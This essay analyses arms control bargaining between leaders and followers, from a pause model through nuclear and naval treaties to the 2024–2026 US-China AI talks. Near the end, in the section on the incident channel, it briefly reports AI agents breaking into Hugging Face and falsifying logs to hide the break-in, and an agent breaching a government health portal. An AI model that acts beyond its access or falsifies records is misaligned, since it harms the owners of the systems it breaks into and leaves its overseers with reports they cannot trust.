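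In Gan's results, whether a weak follower makes a better partner depends on the kind of weakness. If the follower has less compute, the agreement is easier to maintain because cheating takes longer to work. A follower that was six months behind but had as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. But if the follower expects a smaller share of control in an open race, it is harder to hold to the agreement. Cooperation fails at month 19 if that expected share is 50%, at month 11 if it is 45%, and at month 3 if it is 40%.

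This second finding seems to contradict the simple bargaining model, in which a follower with worse prospects settles for less. The results differ because Gan assumes that a pause preserves the share each side would have had in an open race. A weaker follower therefore receives less for cooperating, while the reward for a successful breakout stays the same. A separate payment to the follower could increase what it gains from cooperating.

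These dates are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan chose how much the model's governments value control and survival, and assumed that the follower would always have 12 months to detect and respond to cheating by the leader. The model includes the cost of monitoring but not the security lost by admitting inspectors. It also treats a temporary lead as decisive. In the main calibration, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader. But the leader still reaches the final milestone first after the pause ends, so the follower gains nothing by cheating if only finishing first matters.

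Greater fear of disaster does not always make the agreement stronger, either. Gan also runs the model with the risks from the scenario it is based on, where a full race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather stay paused than restart the race, even after catching the follower cheating, so its threat to respond is not believable until about six months of safety research have made racing less dangerous. Cooperation lasts only from then until month 10. When the risk of catastrophe is 28%, the threat is believable from the start, but the states gain less from cooperating, and at the original cost of monitoring the agreement fails almost immediately.

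## How did unequal positions and bargaining chips work in earlier arms talks?

If the bargaining model is right, a follower that expects to catch up should refuse a freeze, and one that expects to fall further behind should welcome it. The nuclear talks of 1946 and 1972 and China's long refusal to join such talks are a rough test of this prediction. In three other cases, governments built or announced weapons partly to bargain with them: the American battleships of 1921, NATO's missiles in Europe, and President Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear attack.

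### The Baruch Plan and the American monopoly

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had fewer than 20. American officials had reason to expect a short monopoly. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime science policy, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

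A group of experts led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer drafted the first detailed American proposal, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Under this plan, a United Nations authority would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. The authority would spread these plants across several countries, so that no state would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States at the talks, made the plan harsher. He wanted swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and no Soviet veto over it. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Zaidi and Dafoe call this sequence a hidden American veto, because the Soviet Union would reveal its secrets first and the United States could stop partway with little harm to itself.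 This is the commitment problem again, since the follower had to weaken itself before the leader took any step it could not undo.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse. All countries would destroy their atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, each state would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. Under this plan the United States would have to give up its whole advantage at once and rely on Soviet promises. Neither side seemed willing to compromise over the next six months, according to a US Energy Department history, OSTI's *international control*. At the end of December the UN's atomic commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked them.

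The Carnegie Endowment (2005) judged that Stalin was close to having his own bomb and would not accept a plan that might lock in the American lead even briefly. The model predicts this response from a follower that is catching up fast. But Stalin might have refused any terms. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses Soviet cables to show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, worked carefully on their proposals, and even added permanent international inspection in November 1946 after the Americans attacked its absence. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and had understood that Truman wouldn't either.

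Zaidi and Dafoe judge that several causes were each enough to make the plan fail. The two governments distrusted each other, they were in conflict in several parts of the world, and by mid-1946 both were negotiating largely for propaganda. The case is therefore consistent with the theory but a weak test of it. This weakness matters because writers on AI often rely on the case. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that they tend to draw cautionary lessons from the plan's failure, although some want to revive the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control.

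### The rejected freeze, SALT I and Safeguard

The history of the nuclear freeze comes close to a better test, in which the same two countries consider the same proposal after their positions have changed. In January 1967 President Lyndon Johnson proposed that both superpowers freeze their nuclear forces and give up strategic missile defence. The United States was well ahead in nuclear weapons, but the Soviet Union was catching up, and the US government thought it was behind in missile defence. The Soviet government rejected the offer at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, that June. It proposed instead that both sides cut their nuclear forces to equal, lower levels without limiting missile defence.

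By the early 1980s the Soviet Union had the larger arsenal and the United States was building to catch up. Moscow now supported a freeze. Reagan opposed it because it would lock in a Soviet advantage, and called for cuts to equal, lower levels that excluded missile defence. *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip?* (Cooper, 2025) points out that the two governments had switched arguments after the advantage changed sides.

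Cooper, a former Pentagon official who wants the United States to build more nuclear weapons as leverage, admits that this account leaves out domestic politics and much else. The account also depends on what one counts, because the Soviet lead in the 1980s was in total warheads and large land-based missiles, while the United States had better bombers and submarines. Still, the reversal is hard to explain by ideology or national character, which had changed much less than the balance of forces. The reversal is the clearest sign in the Cold War record that a state's view of a freeze depends on how it expects the arms race to go.

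Between those two episodes, in May 1972, the superpowers signed their first limits on nuclear forces, negotiated in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). By then the Soviet Union had passed the United States in land-based intercontinental missiles and was still building them. The United States had more bombers, and in 1970 it had begun to deploy missiles that each carried several warheads aimed at separate targets (MIRVs).

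One of the two agreements froze the number of missile launchers for five years. It allowed the Soviet Union 1,618 land-based launchers and up to 950 on submarines, and the United States 1,054 and up to 710. The Soviet government, which had refused a freeze when it was behind, accepted this one when it had more launchers. The United States accepted the unequal numbers because the agreement did not limit bombers or MIRVs, but the US Senate asked that any later treaty set equal limits.

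The other agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited missile defence, where the United States had a bargaining chip. After Glassboro, Johnson had planned Sentinel, a system to protect American cities. President Richard Nixon renamed it Safeguard in 1969 and redirected it to protect missile and bomber bases. Soviet negotiators preferred a treaty on missile defence alone, but Nixon insisted on limiting offensive missiles as well, and in May 1971 the two governments agreed to settle both together. In effect, the United States accepted limits on Safeguard, and the Soviet Union stopped adding launchers. The ABM Treaty allowed each side two defended sites, with 100 interceptors at each site.

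The American programme may have helped persuade the Soviet Union to negotiate, but Soviet leaders had probably been moving that way already. In June 1968 the Senate voted money for Sentinel, and three days later Gromyko announced that his government was ready to discuss limits on missile defence. The timing suggests a link, but three days is very little time for a government to reverse such an important policy. Cooper notes that the treaty came less than five years after the Soviet Union refused even to discuss the idea, and credits both the American defences and the MIRVs. The MIRVs could also have changed Soviet minds without Safeguard, because an attacker with many warheads can overwhelm interceptors fairly cheaply.

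Safeguard was also a weak bargaining chip because its support at home was weak. It survived a 1969 Senate vote only because the vice-president broke a tie. The historian James Cameron stresses in *The Double Game* (2018) how far opposition in Congress narrowed Nixon's choices. Nixon may have traded the Soviet Union something he was about to lose anyway. The United States finished a single site, in North Dakota, and the House of Representatives voted to shut it down in October 1975, one day after it became fully operational.

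The United States did not trade away its MIRVs, the programme in which it had its clearest lead. The Soviet Union matched them in about five years. Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more warheads each, so MIRVs became a worry for the United States. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's chief negotiator, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the implications of a world with MIRVs more carefully. A state that expects its lead to be temporary may do better to trade it early, though few people in Washington saw it that way in 1970.

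### China's refusal to join

China had about 620 nuclear warheads in January 2026, compared with 5,042 for the United States and 5,420 for Russia, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates cited in UA.News' *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair*. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, and President Donald Trump said in November that the country would catch up within ten years (Tang, 2026, *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*).

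A follower in this position should refuse a freeze, and China has done so. On October 16, 2026, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that China's forces were on an entirely different scale from those of the United States and Russia, and that asking China to join disarmament talks "at this stage" was unfair, unreasonable and impossible.

Five weeks later, at the Shenzhen summit of November 19, Presidents Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Trump agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals. Xi repeated that the world should eventually abolish nuclear weapons but did not mention China's usual condition that the two larger powers first make deep cuts, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

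The omission might reflect a change of policy, or only courtesy from the summit's host. The new dialogue is consistent with what Mao said in October, because China can talk about risks without giving up any warheads. Daryl Kimball, who directs the association, observes in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the five long-standing nuclear powers have held a similar dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. China also broke off its last nuclear talks with the United States, held in November 2023, over American arms sales to Taiwan.

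China's explanation that it is too far behind to join arms talks deserves some doubt. In 1982 it told the United Nations that other nuclear states should join in once the superpowers had stopped testing and building nuclear weapons and had cut their arsenals by half. The superpowers have since cut by far more than half, and China has not joined. It also refused during the decades when its arsenal was small and barely growing, which a wish to catch up cannot explain.

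Secrecy may better explain China's resistance to arms talks. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, so its deterrent depends on enough missiles surviving an attack. Disclosing how many it has, and letting inspectors confirm the number, would help a rival target them. In this account, from the Polish defence site Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, China's resistance follows from its military doctrine, so a better offer will not remove it. Cooper instead reads China's position as a promise that talks might become possible once it has caught up. If secrecy is the obstacle, a larger arsenal would help only by making China less afraid of disclosure.

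Some limits might suit China even now. New START, the last treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers until it expired in February 2026. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* cites the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks China is unlikely to pass that number even if it fills all its launchers, so it might accept the same ceiling. Unlike a freeze, an equal ceiling well above the follower's present level would leave it room to build.

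Unequal arsenals also make it hard for the country that is ahead to agree to limits. Trump said that when he asks China to stop building, the Chinese ask whether he will give up 2,000 weapons. In Reuters' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*, he said it is difficult "psychologically" for a country with 4,000 weapons to give up half. He had also turned down Putin's offer to keep observing the New START limits while the two countries negotiated. China's refusal is therefore only part of the reason there are no limits.

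### Battleships at Washington, 1921 to 1922

The Washington naval conference is the classic example of a successful bargaining chip. Britain had the world's largest navy, the United States was building ships to overtake it, and Japan came third. In 1916 Congress had authorised 16 capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that were then the main measure of naval strength. Japan also had a large building programme, but its navy was already taking nearly a third of the national budget. If all three countries kept building, Japan would fall further behind the United States.

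The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference in November 1921 by listing the ships that each country should scrap. The United States would give up 30, half of them old and half still under construction. Britain would give up 19 and Japan 17. The remaining fleets would have a ratio of 5:5:3. This would give Japan 60% of American strength, but Japanese naval planners wanted 70%, which they considered the least they needed to defeat a fleet that had crossed the Pacific.

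Hughes had an unusual advantage because a codebreaking office under Herbert Yardley was reading Japanese diplomatic telegrams. On November 28 Tokyo instructed its delegation to hold out for 10:7, then fall back to 10:6.5. If necessary, the delegates could accept 10:6 in return for a limit on fortifications in the Pacific. In the bargaining model's terms, the Americans knew the follower's reservation point. Hughes held to 10:6, and Japan agreed in December.

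In return for Japan accepting a smaller fleet, the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. Japan also kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship on Hughes's list, and the other two countries each got two additional modern ships to balance it. The treaty, signed in February 1922, allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each.

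Historians disagree about how much the American building programme contributed to the settlement. Congress was losing interest in paying for the ships, so Hughes may have offered to scrap vessels that the United States would never have finished. Roger Dingman, in *Power in the Pacific* (1976), emphasises domestic politics in all three capitals. Sadao Asada emphasises the judgement of Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation. Katō had concluded that Japan could neither outbuild so rich a country nor afford to fight it. If Asada is right, the codebreakers saved Hughes half a point on the ratio but did not make Katō willing to settle, and the pressure on Japan came more from the American economy than from the 15 unfinished hulls.

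The hulls probably still mattered somewhat. Before 1916, Japanese leaders could hope that Americans would not spend their wealth on a navy, but that year they saw Congress vote to do so.

The bargain held for about 14 years. It did not limit the number of cruisers, so the navies competed in cruisers instead. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio from the start, and once they became dominant in Tokyo, Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. A follower may accept a smaller share while it is weak but still regard the terms as temporary.

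### NATO's missiles and the INF Treaty

In 1976 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads that could reach all of western Europe but not the United States. NATO had no land-based missiles in western Europe that could strike back at Soviet territory. European governments worried that an American president would have to choose between doing nothing and starting an intercontinental nuclear war.

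On December 12, 1979, NATO decided to deploy 572 American missiles (108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles). It also offered to negotiate, and scheduled the first deployments for 1983 to leave time for talks. Cooper takes the name "dual-track" from this decision and uses it for any policy of building weapons while proposing to limit them.

At first the bargaining chip led to no agreement. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the whole deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20s and older missiles of the same kind. The Soviet government refused because it would have had to destroy existing missiles in exchange for the cancellation of planned ones. The following summer the two chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, privately worked out a compromise that allowed each side 75 launchers in Europe and no Pershing IIs, but both governments rejected it.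 Huge crowds in western Europe were protesting against the missiles, which gave the Soviet government good reason to hope that NATO would abandon the deployment.

NATO went ahead in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out and did not agree to return until January 1985. In December 1987 Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

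American officials who worked on the treaty told Cooper that the deployments were essential. One said the Soviets "wouldn't have done it" without them. These officials have every reason to credit their own side's policy, and Cooper does not compare their recollections with any Soviet testimony. Amy Woolf, a former analyst for Congress whom Cooper quotes, replies that correlation is not causation, and that domestic politics, budgets and technology also gave Soviet leaders reasons to negotiate. Woolf and the Russian arms control expert Pavel Podvig give more of the credit to Gorbachev.

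Cooper's best answer is that the Soviet Union agreed to resume talks in January 1985, two months before Gorbachev took power. He adds that the cost of the arms race may have helped bring a reformer to the top. But the Soviet government conceded little by resuming talks, and the concessions that made the treaty possible came later, under Gorbachev. The government still tied a deal on missiles in Europe to limits on American missile defence, and it did not drop that condition until February 1987.

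Cooper also presents the total ban as a bold new demand made after the talks resumed, but Reagan had proposed the core of it in 1981. This correction helps his argument in one way, because it shows that the Soviet Union accepted in 1987 something close to what it had refused before the missiles arrived. Most likely, the deployment was necessary for this particular treaty, because without it NATO would have had nothing comparable to remove, but it would not have been enough with a different leader in Moscow.

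### The programme that Reagan would not trade

In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme that aimed to shoot down nuclear missiles, partly from space. No such system existed, and many scientists doubted that one could work, but Soviet leaders took the programme seriously. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, hoped to trade it for deep cuts in Soviet missiles, but Reagan wanted to build it.

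At Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986, Gorbachev offered to halve the two countries' strategic weapons and remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe. By the end of the second day, he and Reagan were discussing the elimination of all nuclear weapons. But Gorbachev required that research on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US missile defense program, be confined to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and they left without an agreement.

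Reagan had tried to reassure Gorbachev by promising to share the finished SDI technology. Gorbachev answered that the United States would not even share equipment for dairies. His doubt was reasonable, because if SDI had worked, the United States would have been safe from retaliation and under no pressure to keep the promise.

Four months later Gorbachev agreed to sign a treaty on intermediate-range missiles without limits on SDI. In 1989 his government also stopped requiring limits on SDI as a condition for the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START). The two countries signed START in July 1991, and it cut the Soviet force of heavy missiles from 308 to 154. The United States obtained both treaties without conceding anything on SDI.

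Admirers of Reagan conclude that his refusal to trade SDI made it more valuable. Cooper more cautiously treats the prospect of SDI as one source of pressure behind START, along with two new American missiles. Podvig, who worked from Soviet documents in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017), finds that SDI mainly complicated the talks. Soviet planners quickly identified cheaper ways to defeat a missile shield and did not try to build a matching one. Podvig's account fits the order of events better, since Gorbachev made his concessions after he stopped insisting on limits to SDI. In 1986, SDI was an obstacle to the largest nuclear cuts the two governments ever discussed.

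A similar doubt applies to the other START chips. Cooper says the United States curtailed its heavy MX missile and cancelled the mobile versions because START had closed the gap they were meant to fill. But President George H. W. Bush made those cancellations in the months after the treaty was signed, while the Soviet Union was falling apart, which would have given him grounds to make them anyway.

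### What the successful trades had in common

| Talks | Who was ahead | How the gap was moving | What was on offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | United States, with a monopoly | Closing | UN control of atomic plants, with American bombs given up last | No agreement |
| Washington, 1921–22 | Britain and the United States over Japan | Widening between the United States and Japan | Scrapping of ships and a 5:5:3 ratio | Treaty |
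| SALT I, 1972 | Each in some weapons | Soviet Union gaining in launchers | Limits on Safeguard with a freeze on launchers | Two agreements |
| Missiles in Europe, 1979–87 | Soviet Union | Closing once NATO deployed | American missiles for Soviet ones | Treaty |
| SDI at Reykjavik, 1986 | United States, in research | Unclear | Deep cuts if SDI stayed in the laboratory | No agreement, then two treaties without limits on SDI |
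| China, to 2026 | United States and Russia | Closing | Talks on limiting arsenals | Dialogue on risk only |

States that were behind but catching up refused limits that would have kept them behind, as the Soviet Union did in 1946 and 1967 and China does now. Japan, which was losing ground, accepted a limit of 60% of American capital ship tonnage. This pattern matches the theory and counts against the common assumption that weakness in itself makes a state willing to accept limits.

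Hawks such as Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that China favours AI agreements because it is behind and wants to slow everyone else down, and because it intends to cheat. Yet China is also behind in nuclear weapons, and it has spent decades avoiding limits on them. A state that is behind will favour some agreements and oppose others, depending on whom they bind, so neither its interest in talks nor its refusal is much evidence of whether it is acting in good faith.

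When bargaining chips worked, the rival believed both that the weapons might really arrive and that their owner would stop if it got what it wanted. Hughes named the ships he would scrap. NATO linked its deployment to an offer to negotiate from the first day. Reagan met the first condition with SDI but not the second, so Gorbachev could not get him to give up the programme, whatever he conceded in return.

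These two conditions conflict. Governments are most willing to give up a programme that has opponents at home, as the battleships, Safeguard and the NATO missiles had. But a rival that sees this opposition may wait for it to succeed, as the Soviet Union did from 1979 to 1983. A programme popular enough to convince a rival, meanwhile, acquires defenders. Kissinger supported the cruise missile in the early 1970s partly as a bargaining chip, then found that the armed forces wanted to keep it.

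In each successful trade, the two sides also gave up similar things, such as battleships for battleships, so both could judge what they were getting. Deals to lift economic sanctions lack this symmetry, because one side gives up a weapon and the other only stops withholding goods.

Six cases are too few to show how often bargaining chips work, particularly when they are the famous ones. People who recommend building weapons for leverage cite the INF Treaty but rarely mention MIRVs, which won no Soviet concession and left both countries with larger arsenals. Restraint has a poor recent record as well. Cooper shows that three American administrations held their nuclear forces roughly steady while asking Russia and China for talks, and got very little apart from the extension of New START in 2021. Restraint was not enough, but this does not show that a build-up would have done better, since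 China might have answered by building faster.

### Why AI is harder to count

Every limit these governments signed applied to physical objects. Battleships took years to build, in shipyards that foreign attachés could watch. Satellites could photograph missile silos and submarines in port, and the SALT agreements barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors watched missiles being destroyed and were stationed outside a missile factory in each country.

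An AI model is a file, so a government that agreed to give one up could keep a copy on a few hard drives, and no inspector could prove that it had not. Inspectors also could not easily tell military AI from civilian AI, the difficulty that Vaynman and Volpe raised. Dodge and Hochberg make the same point in a passage that they say Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote. They conclude that it is a mistake to apply the "count-and-cap" methods of arms control to AI at all.

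Dodge and Hochberg go too far when they extend this argument to chips and electricity. Large data centres are full of expensive hardware and draw as much power as a town. Dodge and Hochberg also want the United States to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and remote computing, which would require tracking them, though they admit that the present controls leak. If governments can learn to count chips well enough to withhold them, they can probably count them well enough to support some kind of ceiling, perhaps even a ratio like the one agreed at Washington.

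A chip count would be a less stable measure of capability than battleship tonnage was. A ton of battleship was roughly as useful in 1930 as in 1922, but a fixed quantity of compute allows more capable models every year because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips. A cap on chips could also shift the competition elsewhere. The navies of the 1920s turned to cruisers, and the superpowers of the 1970s to extra warheads, because their treaties did not limit them. Under a chip cap, the obvious way to compete would be to develop better algorithms, which satellites cannot detect.

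Even weapons that could be counted were sometimes hidden. Russia secretly developed and tested a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned, and the United States left the treaty over it in 2019. The United States was able to find the missile because missiles must be flight-tested before anyone can rely on them, but a secret AI training run needs no test that a foreign government could see.

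## Has China's position changed what it will discuss and sign?

China has trailed the United States at the AI frontier throughout their AI talks, so being behind cannot by itself explain why China agrees to more now than it did in 2024. Since then, Chinese diplomats have gone from dismissing American fears of runaway AI to agreeing on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither government has accepted a limit on its compute or its models' capabilities.

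### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The talks grew out of a meeting between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping near San Francisco in November 2023. Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line for AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. A large American delegation arrived in Geneva for the first session on May 14, 2024. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese side dismissed the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned the conversation to export controls, which Beijing saw as another effort to hold China back.

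The Chinese account of the session is more polite. In Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), three research assistants at the university's AI governance centre describe it as in-depth, professional and constructive. They list its subjects as the risks of AI, global governance and the two sides' other concerns, which could include chips.

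The Chinese delegates may have raised export controls to avoid the subject or to seek a concession in return for accepting limits, and neither account shows which. In the bargaining model, a concession can make an unattractive limit acceptable to a follower, and looser chip controls would have been an obvious one to ask for.

Six months later, at a summit in Lima, Peru, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which would be much broader. The narrower version, which the Fudan researchers give, would still let either country use AI to detect a launch or sort through warnings. Neither side gave up much, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine start a nuclear war. But China made the statement while the chip controls were still in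 place, so it was willing to make at least some agreements despite its complaints about them.

### A long break, then Beijing

The United States, the leader in AI, lost interest in talks after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and the second session never took place. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that he urged the new team to continue the dialogue but that they "didn't seem particularly interested". Sullivan was defending his own work, but the new administration's public statements support his account. In February 2025 Vice-President J.D. Vance told an AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, in a speech that Dodge and Hochberg quote with some approval.

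The administration changed its mind in the spring of 2026. On April 7, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Within weeks, American and Chinese officials were again quietly discussing an emergency channel. US officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm about Mythos in both capitals had prompted the talks.

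After visiting Beijing from May 13 to 15, Trump said that he and Xi had talked about possibly working together on guardrails. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised a protocol on best practices that would keep advanced models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals. On May 19, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed only that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, did not mention a protocol or non-state actors.

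The Fudan researchers think Bessent chose to focus on non-state actors because they threaten both countries, which moved the conversation away from the countries' military rivalry. That seems right, and that focus also meant that neither government had to discuss rules for its own conduct. The researchers were warier of Bessent's remark that the United States would put American best practices and values into AI models and then "roll those out to the world", which they took as a bid to write the rules for everyone.

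### Washington and the incident channel

In the September before the next summit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI and continued chip restrictions on China. Trump played down a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". Guo said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) also quotes the state-run Global Times, which called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

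Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, were due to meet in New York the following weekend. Bessent expected them to discuss both open-weight and closed models, according to *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). A rule on open-weight models would restrict China more, because Chinese developers release many of their best models for anyone to download, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs closed.

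Xi then spent three days in Washington. The two governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported.

The two announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word, except that the White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government calls them an "AI Dialogue". Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake, so US officials now say "super intelligence" when they mean AI of any kind. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, but an American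 official who speaks of talks on superintelligence may just mean talks on AI.

According to the White House, the two presidents had agreed to use the new term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reported that the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The ministry continued to write "artificial intelligence". The word itself matters little, but the governments described even an uncontested point differently, which is a reason for caution when only one of them reports an agreement.

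Much about the channel is still undecided. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Triolo thinks an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country is a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, expects the channel to cover accidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an unintended cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

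Both of VOA's examples involve American technology. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide the break-in, and an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal. If the most capable agents cause the most serious incidents, the leader may at first have more to report than the follower. China could also learn something from each report about what American systems can do.

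### Shenzhen in two versions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He presented this as one of the trip's main achievements, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), does not mention military AI. It reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control. His remark comes at the end of a paragraph that also covers Taiwan, trade, drugs, deportations and telephone fraud. Xinhua also reports that Trump proposed more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence" (超级智能), his term, which it uses only when paraphrasing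 him.

The two versions are compatible, because keeping AI under human control could include military AI. But only the American side has reported a promise about military operations, which is much more specific than a general principle. *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*, in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, lists finance, trade and foreign policy officials accompanying each president, but no one from either defence ministry.

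Bessent also described the agreement in two ways, saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would prevent a ship's defences from firing at an incoming missile on their own. The second would allow that, and would also let a swarm of drones pick its own targets and fire after a commander had ordered the attack. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained which operations count as major, how much a human must do, or how either side would check that the other was complying.

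Even if Bessent's account is accurate, China may not have changed its position. In March 2026 its defence ministry had already called for all relevant weapon systems to remain under human control. The ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, was answering a question about reports that the US Department of War wanted American companies to allow unrestricted military use of their AI, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). The United States may have moved closer to China's stated position on human control. The agreement gives the United States no way to find out whether the Chinese armed forces follow that principle.

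Trump described the discussion more loosely than Bessent did. He told NBC that he and Xi both thought at least minimal limits on AI would be good. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*).

Trump and Xi may soon have a chance to be more precise. Trump told Fox News in early December that Xi would attend the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15, as Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reported. The summit would be their fourth meeting of the year.

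### What Chinese officials and scholars say they want

Chinese officials nearly always pair AI governance with AI development. Guo's statement in May said that the two "leading AI powers" should promote AI's development and improve its governance. In June another foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, said that AI is not the exclusive domain of major countries and should not become an arena of confrontation (Xinhua, *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation*, 2026). At a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi called for a global effort and objected to the "overstretching" of national security (Ng and Chan, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, 2026).

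The usual Chinese complaint about measures such as chip controls is "overstretching." On this view, good governance includes access to the technology, so a safety agreement that left the controls in place would give China only part of what it asks for. The Fudan researchers call chips the most consequential and most easily verified test of whether either side is sincere about the AI dialogue.

China would benefit from this definition of governance, which is a reason for some scepticism. A country that is behind in AI naturally objects to monopoly, and Chinese officials said little about access when their own government held up purchases of Nvidia H200 chips that Washington had approved. The Fudan researchers defend that decision. Washington wanted a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which the researchers say raised fears of tampering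 and back doors. They conclude that China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" in place of fair market access, or to build important infrastructure on chips that another government can cut off.

On safety, the same researchers sound much like their American counterparts. They argue that the two countries share an interest in keeping terrorists and criminals from using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that many risks become visible only after a model is in wide use. They expect cooperation in particular areas but think conditions are poor for comprehensive cooperation. The three are research assistants and do not speak for the government, but their analysis closely follows its public positions. They do not present a freeze or a limit on compute as something China wants.

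Some Chinese officials seem worried about AI for their own reasons. In 2026, the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, called for the country to speed up work on a system for managing AI security risks. The minister was writing at least partly for officials at home, so the statement is harder to dismiss as a message for American negotiators.

### Do the talks happen because the United States leads?

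Bessent thinks China's position has changed what it will discuss. In Beijing in May, he said the United States could have "wholesome discussions" with China "because we are in the lead", and that he doubted the same talks would happen if China were that far ahead (Avcioglu 2026). According to the Fudan researchers, he also said the American lead was why China was interested in guardrails.

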